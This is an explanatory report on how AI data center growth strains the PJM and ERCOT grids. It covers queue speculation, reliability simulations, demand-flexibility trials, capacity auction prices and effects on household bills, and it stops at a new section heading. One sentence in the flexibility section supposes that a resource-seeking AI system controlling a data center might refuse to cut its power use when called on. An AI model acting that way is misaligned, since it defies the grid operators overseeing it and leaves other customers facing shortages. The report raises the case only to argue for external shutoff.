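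In January 2026, PJM (2026) forecast that its summer peak would grow by 65,733 MW in ten years, to 222,106 MW. It expects energy use to grow faster than the peak (5.3% a year versus 3.6%), which is consistent with demand from customers that run day and night. Average demand would rise from about 62% of the summer peak to 74%, leaving less idle capacity outside peak hours and fewer weeks of low demand in which operators could take power plants out of service for repairs.

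### Why connection requests overstate demand

The largest numbers in news reports usually come from connection queues. Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* (2025) reports that large loads waiting to connect to ERCOT's grid in Texas rose from about 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025. Henry's *Large Load Update* similarly shows the demand under study rising from just under 72 GW to over 200 GW in the 11 months to October 2025. By August 2026 the queue had reached about 474 GW, according to Utility Dive (2026). That is more than five times the highest demand ERCOT has ever served, and data centers made up about 90% of the queue.

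Chip production alone rules out most of these projects in the near term. Even if Texas received all 25 GW of AI servers that the world's memory factories can support each year, filling the data centers in the queue would take around 15 years.

In ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*, Matthew Boms of the Texas Advanced Energy Business Alliance said companies only had to fill out an information form to join the queue, and speculators did so without arranging finance or permits. A developer can also file requests in several places and build in only one. Even for real projects, operators tend to request more power than they will use at first, because they install servers gradually and often order a larger connection than they need.

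An unofficial tally of ERCOT's reports, lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record* (2026), counts 3.9 GW of these loads in operation in March 2026, equal to 0.9% of the queue as it stood two months later. Most of the queued projects were not due to open yet, so this percentage is not a completion rate. ERCOT told regulators in August that 17 large loads, most of them data centers, were close to connecting. Together they would draw up to 6.6 GW, only after ramping up for about five years.

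PJM discounts such requests by rule. It treats a project as firm if the customer has signed a service agreement or committed to paying for construction. It assumes that most firm projects will use 70% of the capacity they requested and take at least three years to reach that level. In most zones, it counts nothing for other projects before 2030 and half as much as for firm projects after that, and then often reduces them again to fit national forecasts. A request for 1,000 MW therefore typically adds 700 MW to the forecast if it is firm and at most 350 MW if it isn't. Utilities sometimes discount requests before PJM does. American Electric Power, for example, had already cut its less certain requests by more than half.

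Largely because of this vetting, PJM lowered its forecast for the summer of 2028 by 4,414 MW, or 2.6%. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott called on August 3, 2026, for a halt to new data center connections until questions about their use of energy, water and public funds were answered. ERCOT set out to audit hundreds of proposals by December 10. Sorting real projects from speculative ones matters for household bills as well as planning, because customers can end up paying for capacity to serve data centers that are never built.

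### How earlier forecasts went wrong

Forecasts that computers would overwhelm the grid are older than the AI boom. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity, and that half of the grid could be powering the digital economy within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found the 8% estimate about eight times too high.

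Huber and Mills assumed that computers and network equipment drew far more power than measurements showed. They also extrapolated from the boom without allowing enough for gains in efficiency. Over the following years, flat screens replaced monitors that used more power, computers began switching to sleep mode when idle, and data centers ran more work on each server.

Forecasters now have better evidence of current electricity use because they can count chips, look up how much power each one draws and compare the result with companies' own records. Koomey was among the outside experts who reviewed the Spencer and Singh report. The second mistake is harder to avoid, because nobody can measure how many AI agents people will run in 2032 or how efficient the chips will be.

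Forecasts have also been too low. Behr (2026) reports in *PJM trims projections of AI-driven electricity demand* that in 2021 PJM expected its summer peak to grow by only 0.3% a year. Over ten years that would add 3% to the peak, while the growth PJM now expects would add 42%. PJM's much shorter-term forecast of data center load was also too low. It forecast about 7,700 MW for July 2025, about 6% less than utilities recorded, and in Dominion's zone the actual load was 12% above the forecast.

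Weather can matter more than either error. PJM's January forecast implied a summer 2026 peak of about 156,400 MW in typical weather, but demand reached about 168,000 MW in the July heat wave. The difference was larger than the data center load that utilities had reported the summer before.

### How fast supply can grow

New power plants and lines relieve a shortage, but they take longer to build than many data centers. Spencer and Singh report these waiting times:

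- two to three years for a transformer, which changes the voltage between power lines and customers;
- around five years for a gas turbine;
- five to ten years for a grid connection in many places.

The IEA's 2025 report on energy and AI estimated that new transmission lines in advanced economies take four to eight years to build. A utility that orders a turbine at the end of 2026 can expect it around the end of 2031, after the period that most of these forecasts cover.

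Some kinds of supply grow faster. Texas added about 23 GW of generating capacity between 2024 and 2025, according to Latitude Media. But wind and solar, which don't always produce power when demand is highest, dominate the plants now waiting to connect there. Spencer and Singh count 225 GW of wind and solar in the queue and 57 GW of gas, though batteries are the largest single technology. Technology companies have also signed conditional agreements to buy power from 45 GW of small nuclear reactors, but the IEA doesn't expect any of them to run before about 2030.

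Because grid connections are slow, some developers plan to generate their own electricity on site. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generation could power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. Satellite images show that developers have started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of these projects.

On-site plants need spare generators because one may fail and because an AI data center's demand can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second. The IEA calculates that a site has to install 30 to 70% more generating capacity than it uses. At those ratios, 15 to 27 GW of generators could serve about 9 to 21 GW of demand. Batteries can absorb the fastest swings, and the agency expects data centers to have 20 to 25 GW of them by 2030.

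On-site generation leaves more grid electricity for everyone else, but data centers that use it still compete with utilities for turbines from the same manufacturers and gas from the same pipelines. Turbine manufacturers' orders rose by 70% in 2025, and a developer that buys one of the next available turbines may delay a plant that would have served households. The relief may also be temporary. Charles River Associates notes that if a data center uses its own generators only until it gets a grid connection, its demand on the grid is merely delayed.

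### The arithmetic of unchecked growth

A simple formula gives the time until data centers would need all the world's electricity if their demand kept growing at a constant rate:

years = ln(supply/demand) / ln(1 + growth rate),

where ln is the natural logarithm. In 2025 the world used 28,600 TWh and data centers used 485 TWh. At 17% a year, the answer is

ln(28,600/485) / ln(1.17) = 4.08/0.157 = 26 years.

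For AI-focused centers, which start from about 150 TWh but grew by 50% in 2025, it is

ln(28,600/150) / ln(1.5) = 5.25/0.405 = 13 years.

Supply would also grow in the meantime. If it grows at a rate *s*, the bottom of the fraction becomes ln[(1 + growth rate)/(1 + *s*)]. The last column of the table uses 3.6% for *s*, the rate at which the IEA expects world demand to grow until 2030.

| Demand | Growth per year | Years with fixed supply | Years with growing supply |
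|---|---|---|---|
| All data centers, at the 2025 rate | 17% | 26 | 34 |
| All data centers, at the rate the IEA forecasts to 2030 | 14.4% | 30 | 41 |
| AI-focused centers, at the 2025 rate | 50% | 13 | 14 |
| AI-focused centers, at the rate the IEA forecasts to 2030 | 25% | 24 | 28 |

How soon AI-focused data centers would use all the world's electricity depends far more on how fast their consumption grows than on the size of the supply. If their consumption grew 50% a year, doubling the supply would delay that point by less than two years.

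These numbers are not forecasts, because growth rates do not stay constant for decades. Using 28,600 TWh a year would mean drawing 3,265 GW continuously. Memory factories can supply enough memory for 25 GW of AI servers a year, and at that rate, building 3,265 GW of servers would take more than a century. At $40,000 per kilowatt, the servers would cost about $130 trillion, over 30 times the investment that the IEA expects by 2030. Memory production can expand and costs can fall, but both would have to change enormously within 13 years. Long before then, electricity would become too expensive for all but the most valuable computing, unless AI's earnings grew just as fast.

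The formula also averages over the whole world and the whole year. Northern Virginia could run short of electricity in the hours when supply is tightest, even while data centers use less than 3% of the world's electricity.

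## Simulations and trials of grids with many data centers

Planners estimate how often a grid will run short by simulating a future year many times, varying the weather and which power plants are out of order. They usually calculate a loss-of-load expectation, the average number of days a year on which the simulated grid can't meet demand. PJM (2025) explained in a briefing on large loads that it aims to buy enough capacity to keep this figure at 0.1, or one day in ten years.

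### How the simulation works

A planner starts with a demand forecast and a list of the plants likely to exist in the year in question. The planner then

1. takes the weather of a past year, which determines how much people heat and cool their homes and how much the wind and solar plants produce;
2. draws plant failures at random, based on how often each kind of plant breaks down;
3. compares supply with demand in every hour, including whatever batteries, imports and demand response can add;
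4. counts each day with at least one hour of shortage.

After repeating these steps for many combinations of weather and failures, the planner takes a weighted average:

loss-of-load expectation = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ,

where *d* is the number of short days in a simulated year and *p* is that year's probability. If a thousand equally likely years contain 590 short days between them, the loss-of-load expectation is 0.59 days a year. The hours have to run in their real order, because a battery that runs down on a cold evening may still be empty the next morning. E3 (2025), a consulting firm that reviewed PJM's model, describes a growing consensus among planners in favor of this chronological method.

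New demand can change the result sharply, as a toy example illustrates. Suppose a grid has five 100 MW plants, each with a 5% chance of being broken on any day. Demand peaks at 350 MW on 20 hot days a year and at 150 MW on the remaining mild days. On a hot day, the grid runs short if two or more plants fail, which has a 2.3% chance of happening. Mild days add almost no risk, so the loss-of-load expectation is 0.46 days a year.

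Adding a data center that always draws 100 MW raises demand on hot days to 450 MW, so a single failure is enough to cause a shortage. The probability of a shortage on such a day is 22.6%, and the loss-of-load expectation rises to 4.9 days. Peak demand has grown by 29%, but shortages are more than ten times as frequent. If the data center instead shuts down whenever there isn't enough power for everyone, the loss-of-load expectation for the other customers returns to 0.46 days.

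Plants in the toy grid fail independently, but real plants often fail at the same time. *The Next Decade in PJM* (Resor, Chavin and colleagues, 2026) notes that gas and coal plants break down more often in cold weather, and that winter has become the main season of risk in PJM. During Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, many gas and coal plants broke down while demand was high, and operators narrowly avoided rolling blackouts.

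Outsiders also dispute PJM's modeling. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Ontiveros (2026) say they spent six months reconstructing the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, they estimate that errors in the model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells its own energy model, so it has a commercial interest in this criticism.

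Loss-of-load expectation measures how often shortages happen, but not how long they last or how many people they affect. A day with ten minutes of shortage counts the same as a day with ten hours. For this reason, ERCOT also has standards for the length and size of shortages. Resor and colleagues give these as a 12-hour shortage and a 19 GW shortfall, each no more than once in 100 years.

### Three scenarios for Pennsylvania and PJM

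In September 2026 the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission released a study in which the consultancy Synapse Energy Economics and two partners simulated the whole PJM grid through 2030 in three scenarios.

The reference scenario uses PJM's 2026 demand forecast and assumes that governments and PJM take no further action and that supply improves gradually through 2040. The loss-of-load expectation in 2030 is 0.59 days, nearly six times PJM's standard, mainly because data center demand surges that year. The worst case, with even more data centers and tight limits on new supply, gives 13.2 days a year. Only the third scenario, in which nobody builds new data centers after 2026, meets the standard. According to The Express' *Study warns of electricity shortages unless supply keeps pace* (2026), Abe Silverman, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, said "we're running the grid at the red line"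 when describing the risk with new plants included.

Resor and colleagues, who also work at Synapse, published a similar simulation seven months earlier for Advanced Energy United, a clean energy industry group. Their demand forecast for 2030 was almost the same, with a summer peak only 0.5% higher. In their current-policy scenario, PJM gets every plant already under construction and 90% of those at the engineering stage, as long as they make economic sense. Earlier-stage projects succeed at their historical rate. PJM gains 65 GW of capacity by 2030, but 50 GW of this is solar, which produces nothing on a dark winter morning. In the other scenario, early-stage wind, solar and battery projects succeed at twice the historical rate, and customers become much more flexible.

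| Scenario for PJM in 2030 | Short days per year | Compared with PJM's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania study: no new data centers after 2026 | under 0.1 | meets it |
| Pennsylvania study: reference | 0.59 | 6 times |
| Pennsylvania study: high demand, low supply | 13.2 | 132 times |
| Resor and colleagues: current policy | 1.6 | 16 times |
| Resor and colleagues: more supply and flexible demand | 0.04 | less than half |

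The current-policy result is almost three times the Pennsylvania reference result, even though the same consultancy produced both from nearly identical forecasts of peak demand. Different supply assumptions, or differences in the models themselves, can therefore change the result by that much.

A short day is also a long way from a general blackout. In the current-policy scenario, the average outage lasts 88 minutes, and in the worst hour of the year customers go without 9.3 GW, or 5% of PJM's peak. With one outage per short day and cuts rotated evenly, the average customer would lose power for about

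1.6 × 88 minutes × 5% = 7 minutes a year.

But this average can hide a rare year with long outages in severe cold, when losing heat is dangerous.

### Whether demand can outrun supply for long

These simulations take the growth of data center demand as given. If there aren't enough power plants to serve the new sites, they open anyway and other customers share the shortage.

In the Pennsylvania study's worst case, data centers across PJM add more than 200 TWh of yearly demand between 2029 and 2030. Pennsylvania used about 150 TWh in 2025, and the IEA expects all US data centers to add only about 210 TWh in five years. Using 200 TWh in a year means drawing about 23 GW nonstop, roughly as much as all the AI servers the IEA expects manufacturers to ship worldwide in 2030, including their cooling. From 2031 to 2040, generators in the scenario fall 2 to 19% short of PJM's demand. Companies are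 unlikely to spend $40,000 or more per kilowatt, year after year, on data centers that the grid can't power, so the 13 days are a stress-test result rather than a forecast.

The reference scenario is harder to dismiss, because data centers can connect before anyone has built the plants to serve them. PJM had already failed to buy enough capacity to meet its standard for 2027–28. According to the law firm Babst Calland, PJM's board planned in July 2026 to create a separate service for new large loads that bring too little capacity of their own, and a registry of customers whose power PJM could curtail. The reference scenario assumes no new policies, so it shows the risk if measures like these fail or come too late.

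Critics also question PJM's demand forecast. O'Leary (2026), in *The Risk of Overreaction to Grid Reliability Concerns in Pennsylvania*, cites the analytics firm Enverus, which expects PJM's peak demand to grow only about half as much by 2046 as PJM forecasts. The two forecasts differ most over the next five years. Risk rises steeply when a grid is near its limit, so a forecast error of several gigawatts could account for much of the risk above PJM's standard.

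O'Leary also argues that PJM's 20% reserve margin protects against such risks. That argument is weaker, because the simulation shows shortages even with every plant counted, including the reserves. However, overbuilding would cost customers money too. A gas plant announced in Pennsylvania will cost $3,467 per kilowatt, compared with $907 for one that opened in Ohio in 2023.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Resource Adequacy Report* (2025) gives a much more alarming picture of the whole country. It is best known for finding that blackouts could become 100 times as common by 2030 if plants keep closing and companies add too little firm capacity, meaning plants that can run in any weather. In that scenario, plants with 104 GW of capacity close while data centers add 50 GW of demand. Average shortage hours rise from single digits to more than 800 a year, or 9% of all hours.

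This result also assumes that nobody reacts. As shortages worsened over years, operators and regulators could keep plants open or refuse new connections, and the department has already used emergency orders to stop plants from closing. Clean energy advocates told Utility Dive that the report appeared to exaggerate the risk and undercount what wind, solar and batteries contribute.

NERC's work provides only partly independent support for the department's findings, because the department's fact sheet, *The Department Of Energy's Resource Adequacy Report Affirms The Energy Emergency* (2025), describes them as based on similar work by NERC. ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's six regional bodies, looks ten years ahead in *Resource Adequacy Concerns Loom Amid Surging Load Growth* (2026). It compares each grid's spare capacity with the amount needed to keep shortages to one day in ten years. ReliabilityFirst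 warns that both PJM and MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, could fall short as early as the end of the decade.

ReliabilityFirst looks for the first year of shortage in two cases, one in which only 30% of potential new plants are built and one in which all of them are. Its warning applies if new plants arrive late and owners go ahead with closures they have not yet confirmed. The warning is more cautious than the department's claim and closer to the Pennsylvania reference scenario than to the worst case.

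### What happens if data centers yield at the peak

The risk of shortage depends as much on whether data centers cut their use when supply is tightest as on how large they are. In Resor and colleagues' current-policy scenario, electricity runs short for about 2.3 hours in an average year, by at most 9.3 GW. PJM had about 8 GW of data centers in July 2025 and could add up to 30 GW by 2030. If data centers totaling 38 GW cut their use by a quarter during those hours, they would free about 9.5 GW, slightly more than the largest shortfall. Each site would lose less than 0.01% of its yearly computing. A severe winter would require deeper or longer cuts, and the cuts would help only where power lines could carry the freed electricity to the customers who were short.

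PJM reached a similar conclusion using a different method. PJM (2025) compared supply and demand in five scenarios for 2030, adding favorable assumptions step by step. It assumed that developers would complete 25% more of the plants in its queue than in the past, that government policy would force no plants to close, and that demand response would match its highest level in five years. Even then, it expected that some demand might go unmet. In the last scenario, PJM assumed enough flexible demand to remove the deficit.

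It matters who provides that flexibility. In Resor and colleagues' more reliable scenario, flexible customers and small local resources can cut the 2030 peak by 17%, or about 31 GW, up from about 8 GW today. Much of this comes from air conditioners, water heaters, clothes dryers and electric cars. The grid would have very few outages, partly because households and shops would use less power at the peak while data centers kept running. Few customers would call this crowding out if they volunteered and were paid fairly, but it is crowding out if high prices force poorer households to cut back, even without outages.

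The most widely cited estimate for the whole country comes from Duke University. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Norris, Profeta and colleagues asked how much new demand existing grids could take if it yielded at the peak. They used nine years of hourly demand from 22 regions that together account for about 95% of the US peak. They added a constant new load to each region and cut it whenever the total would have exceeded the region's past summer or winter peak. They then increased the load until the cuts reached a chosen share of its yearly energy:

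curtailment rate = energy given up / energy used if the load ran nonstop.

If new load were cut at a rate of 0.25%, the grids could take 76 GW of it. That is about three times the average power the IEA expects data center growth to add in the United States by 2030. The cuts would occur in about 85 hours a year, and the new load would keep at least half its power in nearly 90% of those hours. At rates of 0.5% and 1%, the grids could take 98 GW and 126 GW.

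Norris and colleagues present these numbers as a first estimate of spare capacity, not as a plan for connecting data centers. Their calculation leaves out limits on power lines and assumes that the supply that met a past peak is available in every other hour. But owners take plants offline for repairs in the mild months, and solar plants that helped meet a summer afternoon peak produce nothing at night. The national total also doesn't show how much spare capacity there is where data centers cluster. At a rate of 0.5%, PJM could take 18 GW, but it might have to absorb 30 GW by 2030, so on this estimate it would need new supply or deeper cuts.

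*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo et al., 2025) describes a field trial in Phoenix that tested whether AI computers can cut their power use without stopping. The company Emerald AI ran its software on a cluster of 256 AI chips in a commercial data center. Operators labeled each job by how much delay it could tolerate, and the software slowed or paused the flexible jobs while protecting the rest. During a period of peak demand on the local grid, the cluster reduced its power by 25% for three hours and still met its performance targets.

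That cut is about as deep and as long as PJM would need in an average year of the current-policy scenario, but the trial was tiny. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and the building, the cluster would draw about 360 kilowatts at full power and save about 90. PJM's gap of 9.3 GW is about 100,000 times that saving. Emerald AI staff co-wrote the paper, and the mix of jobs chosen for the trial included work that could wait. A data center that mostly answers users' questions in real time has less work it can postpone, although it could send some to another region.

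In October 2025 Emerald AI and its partners announced plans for a much larger test bed, a 96 MW data center in Manassas, Virginia. Shutting down the whole site would cover only about 1% of PJM's gap. Other customers already make large voluntary cuts routinely, such as the 6,100 MW that demand response delivered in PJM in July 2026, but nobody has shown that AI data centers can make cuts on that scale.

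PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, doubts that they will. The monitor calls the idea that large new data centers need no new capacity "a regulatory fiction" and notes that these centers typically require electricity 99.999% of the time, according to Techstrong.it. That allows about five minutes without power a year, far less than the 2.3 hours in the simulation. But a data center can draw less from the grid without losing power, by slowing its jobs or running on batteries and generators. So the standard makes a complete shutdown unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a partial cut like the one in Phoenix.

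The monitor has a stronger objection about cost. It estimates that flexible data centers that bring no new generation could raise PJM's yearly capacity costs by up to $5.48 billion, and energy costs by billions more. A site that cuts its power use for a few hours still competes for electricity during the rest of the year. Flexibility can therefore prevent a physical shortage while other customers' bills keep rising.

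In the simulations, flexible customers always cut their electricity use when called on. A real data center might not, because its software fails or its owner prefers to pay a penalty, and a resource-seeking AI system in charge of the site would have its own reason to keep computing. In those cases, the grid operator needs a way to cut the site's power from outside, without the cooperation of whoever runs the computers.

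## What market prices show about who can pay

Scarcity raises the price of electricity long before an operator has to cut anyone off. Wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per MWh in the first half of 2026, up 50% from $76.16 a year earlier, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). Energy (the electricity itself) accounted for $23.47 of the increase, and capacity (payments to power plants for being available) accounted for $13.22. PJM runs a separate market for each, and the effect of data centers on prices is much better documented for capacity.

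### How scarcity becomes a price

In the energy market, generators usually offer power for about what it costs them to run for another hour. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first, and the last plant it needs sets the price for all of them. That plant may be an efficient gas plant on a mild night or an old oil-burning unit on a very hot afternoon. Prices also differ by location, because a full power line can keep cheap electricity from reaching customers.

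When reserves run low, PJM adds a shortage premium to the energy price. It did so in 22 five-minute intervals in January 2026, less than two hours in total (PJM, 2026). The main part of the energy price is capped at $3,700 per MWh, although congestion can push a local price higher.

The year's price peaks came during a winter storm and a heat wave. Micek (2026) reports that the day-ahead price for peak hours at PJM's Western Hub, a reference point for traders, reached a record $890.01 per MWh in January and a summer record of $479.27 for July 2. Real-time prices on July 2 reached $989.60 in Dominion's zone, where PJM's data centers are most concentrated, and briefly passed $1,000 in New York City, according to S&P Global's *Extreme US heat wave boosts power prices, demand* (2026). Data centers were only part of the cause, because extreme weather raised everyone's demand and many power plants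 failed.

Wholesale energy in PJM averaged $155.39 per MWh in January and $40.38 in March, but a household on a fixed rate paid the same for each kilowatt-hour in both months. Its supplier covers the difference at first and tries to recover it through later rates.

The capacity market exists because many plants can't cover their fixed costs by selling energy alone. PJM estimates how much capacity it needs in a future year and publishes a schedule of what it will pay for each amount. Plants submit bids, and the price is set where the bids meet the schedule. PJM counts each plant at its accredited capacity, which is its maximum output reduced for the risk that it will fail when supply is tightest. Electricity suppliers pay for capacity according to how much their customers use when demand peaks.

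At the latest price of $325 per megawatt of capacity per day, a data center with constant demand pays about

$325 / 24 hours = $13.54 per MWh.

A household that its utility counts as using 3 kilowatts at the peak costs its supplier about

0.003 MW × $325 × 365 days = $356 a year.

If that household uses the US average of 10,356 kilowatt-hours a year, capacity adds 3.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is about two and a half times what the data center pays, because the household's demand is more concentrated in peak hours. At the 2024/25 price of $28.92, the same household's capacity would have cost about $32 a year. Actual charges are somewhat lower, because PJM requires only 0.94 MW of accredited capacity for each megawatt of peak demand.

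### The July 2026 capacity auction

In July 2026, PJM bought capacity for June 2028 to May 2029 at the capped price of $325, for a total of $16.4 billion (PJM, 2026). The region was still 6,831 MW, or about 4%, short of its reliability requirement. PJM expects a reserve margin of 14.7%, below its 20% target, which makes shortages more likely but not certain. Customers will pay less than $16.4 billion at auction prices, since some suppliers own power plants or have contracts at other prices.

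The table combines prices and costs from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) with Monitoring Analytics' figures for data center demand in each forecast.

| Year of delivery | Price per MW-day | Total cost | Data centers in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | not given |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 7,927 MW |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 11,993 MW |
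| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 17,071 MW |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 21,470 MW |

The governors of PJM's states negotiated the cap, which has applied to the last three auctions. When PJM reran the July auction with the same bids but no cap, the price rose to $554.72 in most of the region and the total cost rose by $13.3 billion. PJM bought only 77 MW more, because almost every plant that could bid had already done so below the cap. Owners might have bid differently if they had known there would be no cap, but in the short run a higher price would mostly have moved money from customers to existing plants.

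New and upgraded capacity fell from 2,668 MW to 774 MW and then 525 MW over PJM's last three auctions, Power Magazine reports, even though high prices are supposed to attract new plants. Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a study for New Jersey's utility regulator, blame permits, scarce equipment and uncertainty about both future demand and PJM's rules. The auction also guarantees a price for only one year, which is little security for a plant that takes decades to pay off. PJM held the July auction about 23 months before the delivery year, instead of the usual more than three years. Julia Hoos of the research firm Aurora Energy warned of "an intervention doom loop", according to Howland (2026) in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*.

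### How much of the cost comes from data centers

Monitoring Analytics attributes $6.3 billion of the July auction's cost to data centers, or 38%. Over four auctions, the figure is $29.4 billion, or 46%. To get these numbers, the monitor compares the actual cost with an estimate of what the auction would have cost without data centers in the demand forecast:

cost due to data centers = actual cost − cost without data centers.

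For the previous auction, Monitoring Analytics (2026) found a difference of $6.5 billion. That was 40% of the actual cost, or a 65.5% increase over the $9.9 billion the auction would otherwise have cost. News reports that use either percentage are describing the same result.

The calculation shows how much data centers raised the total, not how much other people paid, because working data centers pay for capacity too. Any group of customers with the same demand at the peak would have had a similar effect. The monitor singles out data centers because their demand is growing much faster than supply can. RTO Insider quotes the monitor's view that supply would eventually have tightened without them, but slowly enough for the market to react. PJM told its members that an earlier shortfall was due to both "an unprecedented surge in data center load" and delays in global supply chains.

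Most of these data centers didn't exist when PJM bought capacity for them. According to Utility Dive, the monitor attributed about $6.2 billion of the previous auction's cost to sites that companies had not yet built. Those sites will pay part of the bill if they open on time. Otherwise, everyone else will have paid a higher price because of demand that didn't arrive.

That risk now looks substantial. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents household customers, warned that utilities expected 32 GW of new data center demand in PJM by 2028. At its estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt, those data centers would cost about $960 billion to build. Utilities lowered their forecasts in the fall of 2026. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that analysts at the bank Jefferies estimated an emergency purchase to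 fill the shortfall could shrink from 6,800 MW to 630 MW. Lower forecasts can reduce future purchases, but the monitor calls the effect of earlier auctions "irreversible" (Utility Dive, 2026).

### Blaming the model and the auction

Boswall and colleagues place more of the blame on PJM. They argue that its reliability model includes the risk of gas plants freezing in winter but leaves out the extra power they can produce in cold, dense air, and that it gives too little weight to the cold protection owners have added to plants since 2022. They estimate that correcting both errors would have reduced the capacity PJM needed for 2025/26 by about 2.9 GW.

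Such a small change matters because the last few bids are much higher than the rest. In the 2025/26 auction, owners offered 79% of the capacity at $2 to $5 per MW-day, the next 20% at up to $105, and the last 1% at up to $352. Boswall and colleagues calculate that with a corrected model the price would have been $135 instead of $270, customers would have saved $6.7 billion, and PJM would have bought only 14 MW less. They assume that owners would have submitted the same bids under different rules.

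They also complain that PJM pays old and new plants the same price. Existing plants typically bid $8 to $14 per MW-day, so when demand growth requires one expensive new plant, customers pay that plant's price to nearly the whole fleet. Britain avoids this by offering long contracts to qualifying new plants and paying existing ones about $18 in its latest auction.

PJM (2024) rejected similar criticism from the monitor, saying the 2025/26 auction would have reached its maximum price under an alternative to PJM's risk model. That disagreement doesn't refute the monitor's estimate of how much data centers raised the price. On such a steep curve, removing either the modeling errors or the data centers could have lowered the price sharply, so both estimates can be right. But adding them would count some dollars twice.

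### Whether data centers raise household bills

Average electricity bills in New Jersey rose by about 17 to 20% in 2025, and Lahvis and colleagues name PJM's capacity prices as one cause. New Jersey is unusually exposed because its utilities buy power in PJM's markets instead of relying on their own plants. Capacity prices also rose sharply in the neighboring grid, MISO, but Boswall and colleagues note that most households there were unaffected because their utilities had long-term supply arrangements.

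The monitor estimates that data centers' effect on the capacity market added $11.11 per megawatt-hour to wholesale costs across PJM in the first half of 2026. Spread evenly, this would be 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $115 a year for the average US home. The added cost was less than 30% of the increase in wholesale costs over the previous year. But the estimate leaves out any effect of data centers on energy prices and transmission costs (Utility Dive, 2026), so their full effect could be larger.

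Nationally, however, growth in electricity use between 2019 and 2024 tended to lower average retail prices, according to a 2025 comparison of US states by Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Much of what customers pay covers poles, wires and other fixed costs, which a new customer can share. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh, or 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then adds 2 TWh. The fixed cost per kilowatt-hour falls to 9.2 cents if the new equipment needed to serve the data center costs $100 million a year, but rises to 10.8 cents if it costs $300 million.

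Existing customers gain only if the new customer adds less cost per kilowatt-hour than the utility's average. That was easier from 2019 to 2024, when many grids had spare equipment, and the study's data end before PJM's higher capacity prices took effect in June 2025. Comparing states also can't fully separate cause from effect, because large customers may choose places where power is already cheap. Boswall and colleagues also argue that data centers could make electricity cheaper by spreading fixed costs, if PJM reforms its market. The evidence therefore suggests that the effect on bills depends on the grid, and the same data center could lower them where there is spare capacity but raise them in PJM.

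### What a megawatt-hour is worth to a data center

The price at which a data center would give up electricity depends on what it earns from it. For a company that rents out AI chips,

revenue per MWh = hourly rent / power per chip in megawatts.

With its share of the server and the building, a chip draws 1,417 watts under the Charles River Associates assumptions. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour, it earns

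$2 / 0.001417 MW = $1,411 per MWh.

The result is proportional to the rent, so it would be $706 per MWh at $1 an hour and $2,823 at $4. We can check this against construction costs. At the IEA's estimate of $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, a data center that runs nonstop for five years has to earn $913 to $1,142 per MWh to recover its construction cost, without interest. The Maryland office's lower estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt implies $685.

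| Price or value | Dollars per MWh |
|---|---|
| Wholesale power in PJM, all costs, first half of 2026 | 114.50 |
| Average US household rate, 2026 forecast | 180 |
| Western Hub, peak hours of July 2, 2026 | 479 |
| Western Hub record, January 2026 | 890 |
| Revenue from a chip that rents for $2 an hour | 1,411 |
| PJM's cap on the main part of the energy price | 3,700 |
| Value of lost load in ERCOT | about 35,000 |

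At PJM's average wholesale cost in the first half of 2026, electricity for the chip costs 16 cents an hour, or 8% of the rent. If the price of power doubled, the chip would still be very profitable to run. At the July price, a factory that earned $300 from each megawatt-hour would have done better to stop running, while the chip's owner would have kept the chip on. AI companies can therefore outbid most other users at ordinary prices.

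Their advantage is largest once a data center is built. The construction money is already spent, so the owner can pay almost $1,411 per MWh before it makes sense to switch the chips off. A company deciding whether to build also has to recover the construction cost, which at the IEA's figures leaves only about $270 to $500 per MWh for electricity, interest and everything else. Expensive power would therefore discourage new data centers well before it shut down existing ones.

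In a severe shortage, the comparison reverses. The value of lost load is an estimate of what customers would pay to avoid losing one megawatt-hour in an outage. A 2024 study for ERCOT by the Brattle Group, a consultancy, estimated it at about $35,000, or 25 times what the chip earns per megawatt-hour. That average includes businesses, which often lose more than households, and poorer families may be unable to pay what power is worth to them. Still, cutting off homes to keep rented chips running would normally destroy far more value than it saved. PJM's $3,700 cap is also well above the chip's revenue, so an owner who paid the spot price would lose money by running the chip when the price reached the cap. An owner with a fixed-price contract would not have that reason to shut down unless it could sell the unused power back.

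### Why households do not bid against data centers directly

In PJM, a utility or another supplier buys electricity for households, usually at rates a regulator has approved or a contract has fixed. Households don't take part in the hourly market themselves, unlike the customers in the economic bidding models, so a data center next door can't take a home's supply on a hot afternoon by offering more money.

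The capacity cap also prevents a company from securing more capacity for itself by offering PJM $1,000 per MW-day in the auction, but the company can still sign a contract directly with a power plant. In June 2026, PJM began matching large customers with developers of new supply for contracts that often last ten years or more. Contracts for new plants add to supply, while buying an existing plant's output leaves less for everyone else.

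These arrangements protect a household's supply better than its budget. The supplier has to buy capacity at the market price and will try to recover the cost. The household can't refuse to pay for growth it didn't cause.

### Large-load tariffs and the White House pledge

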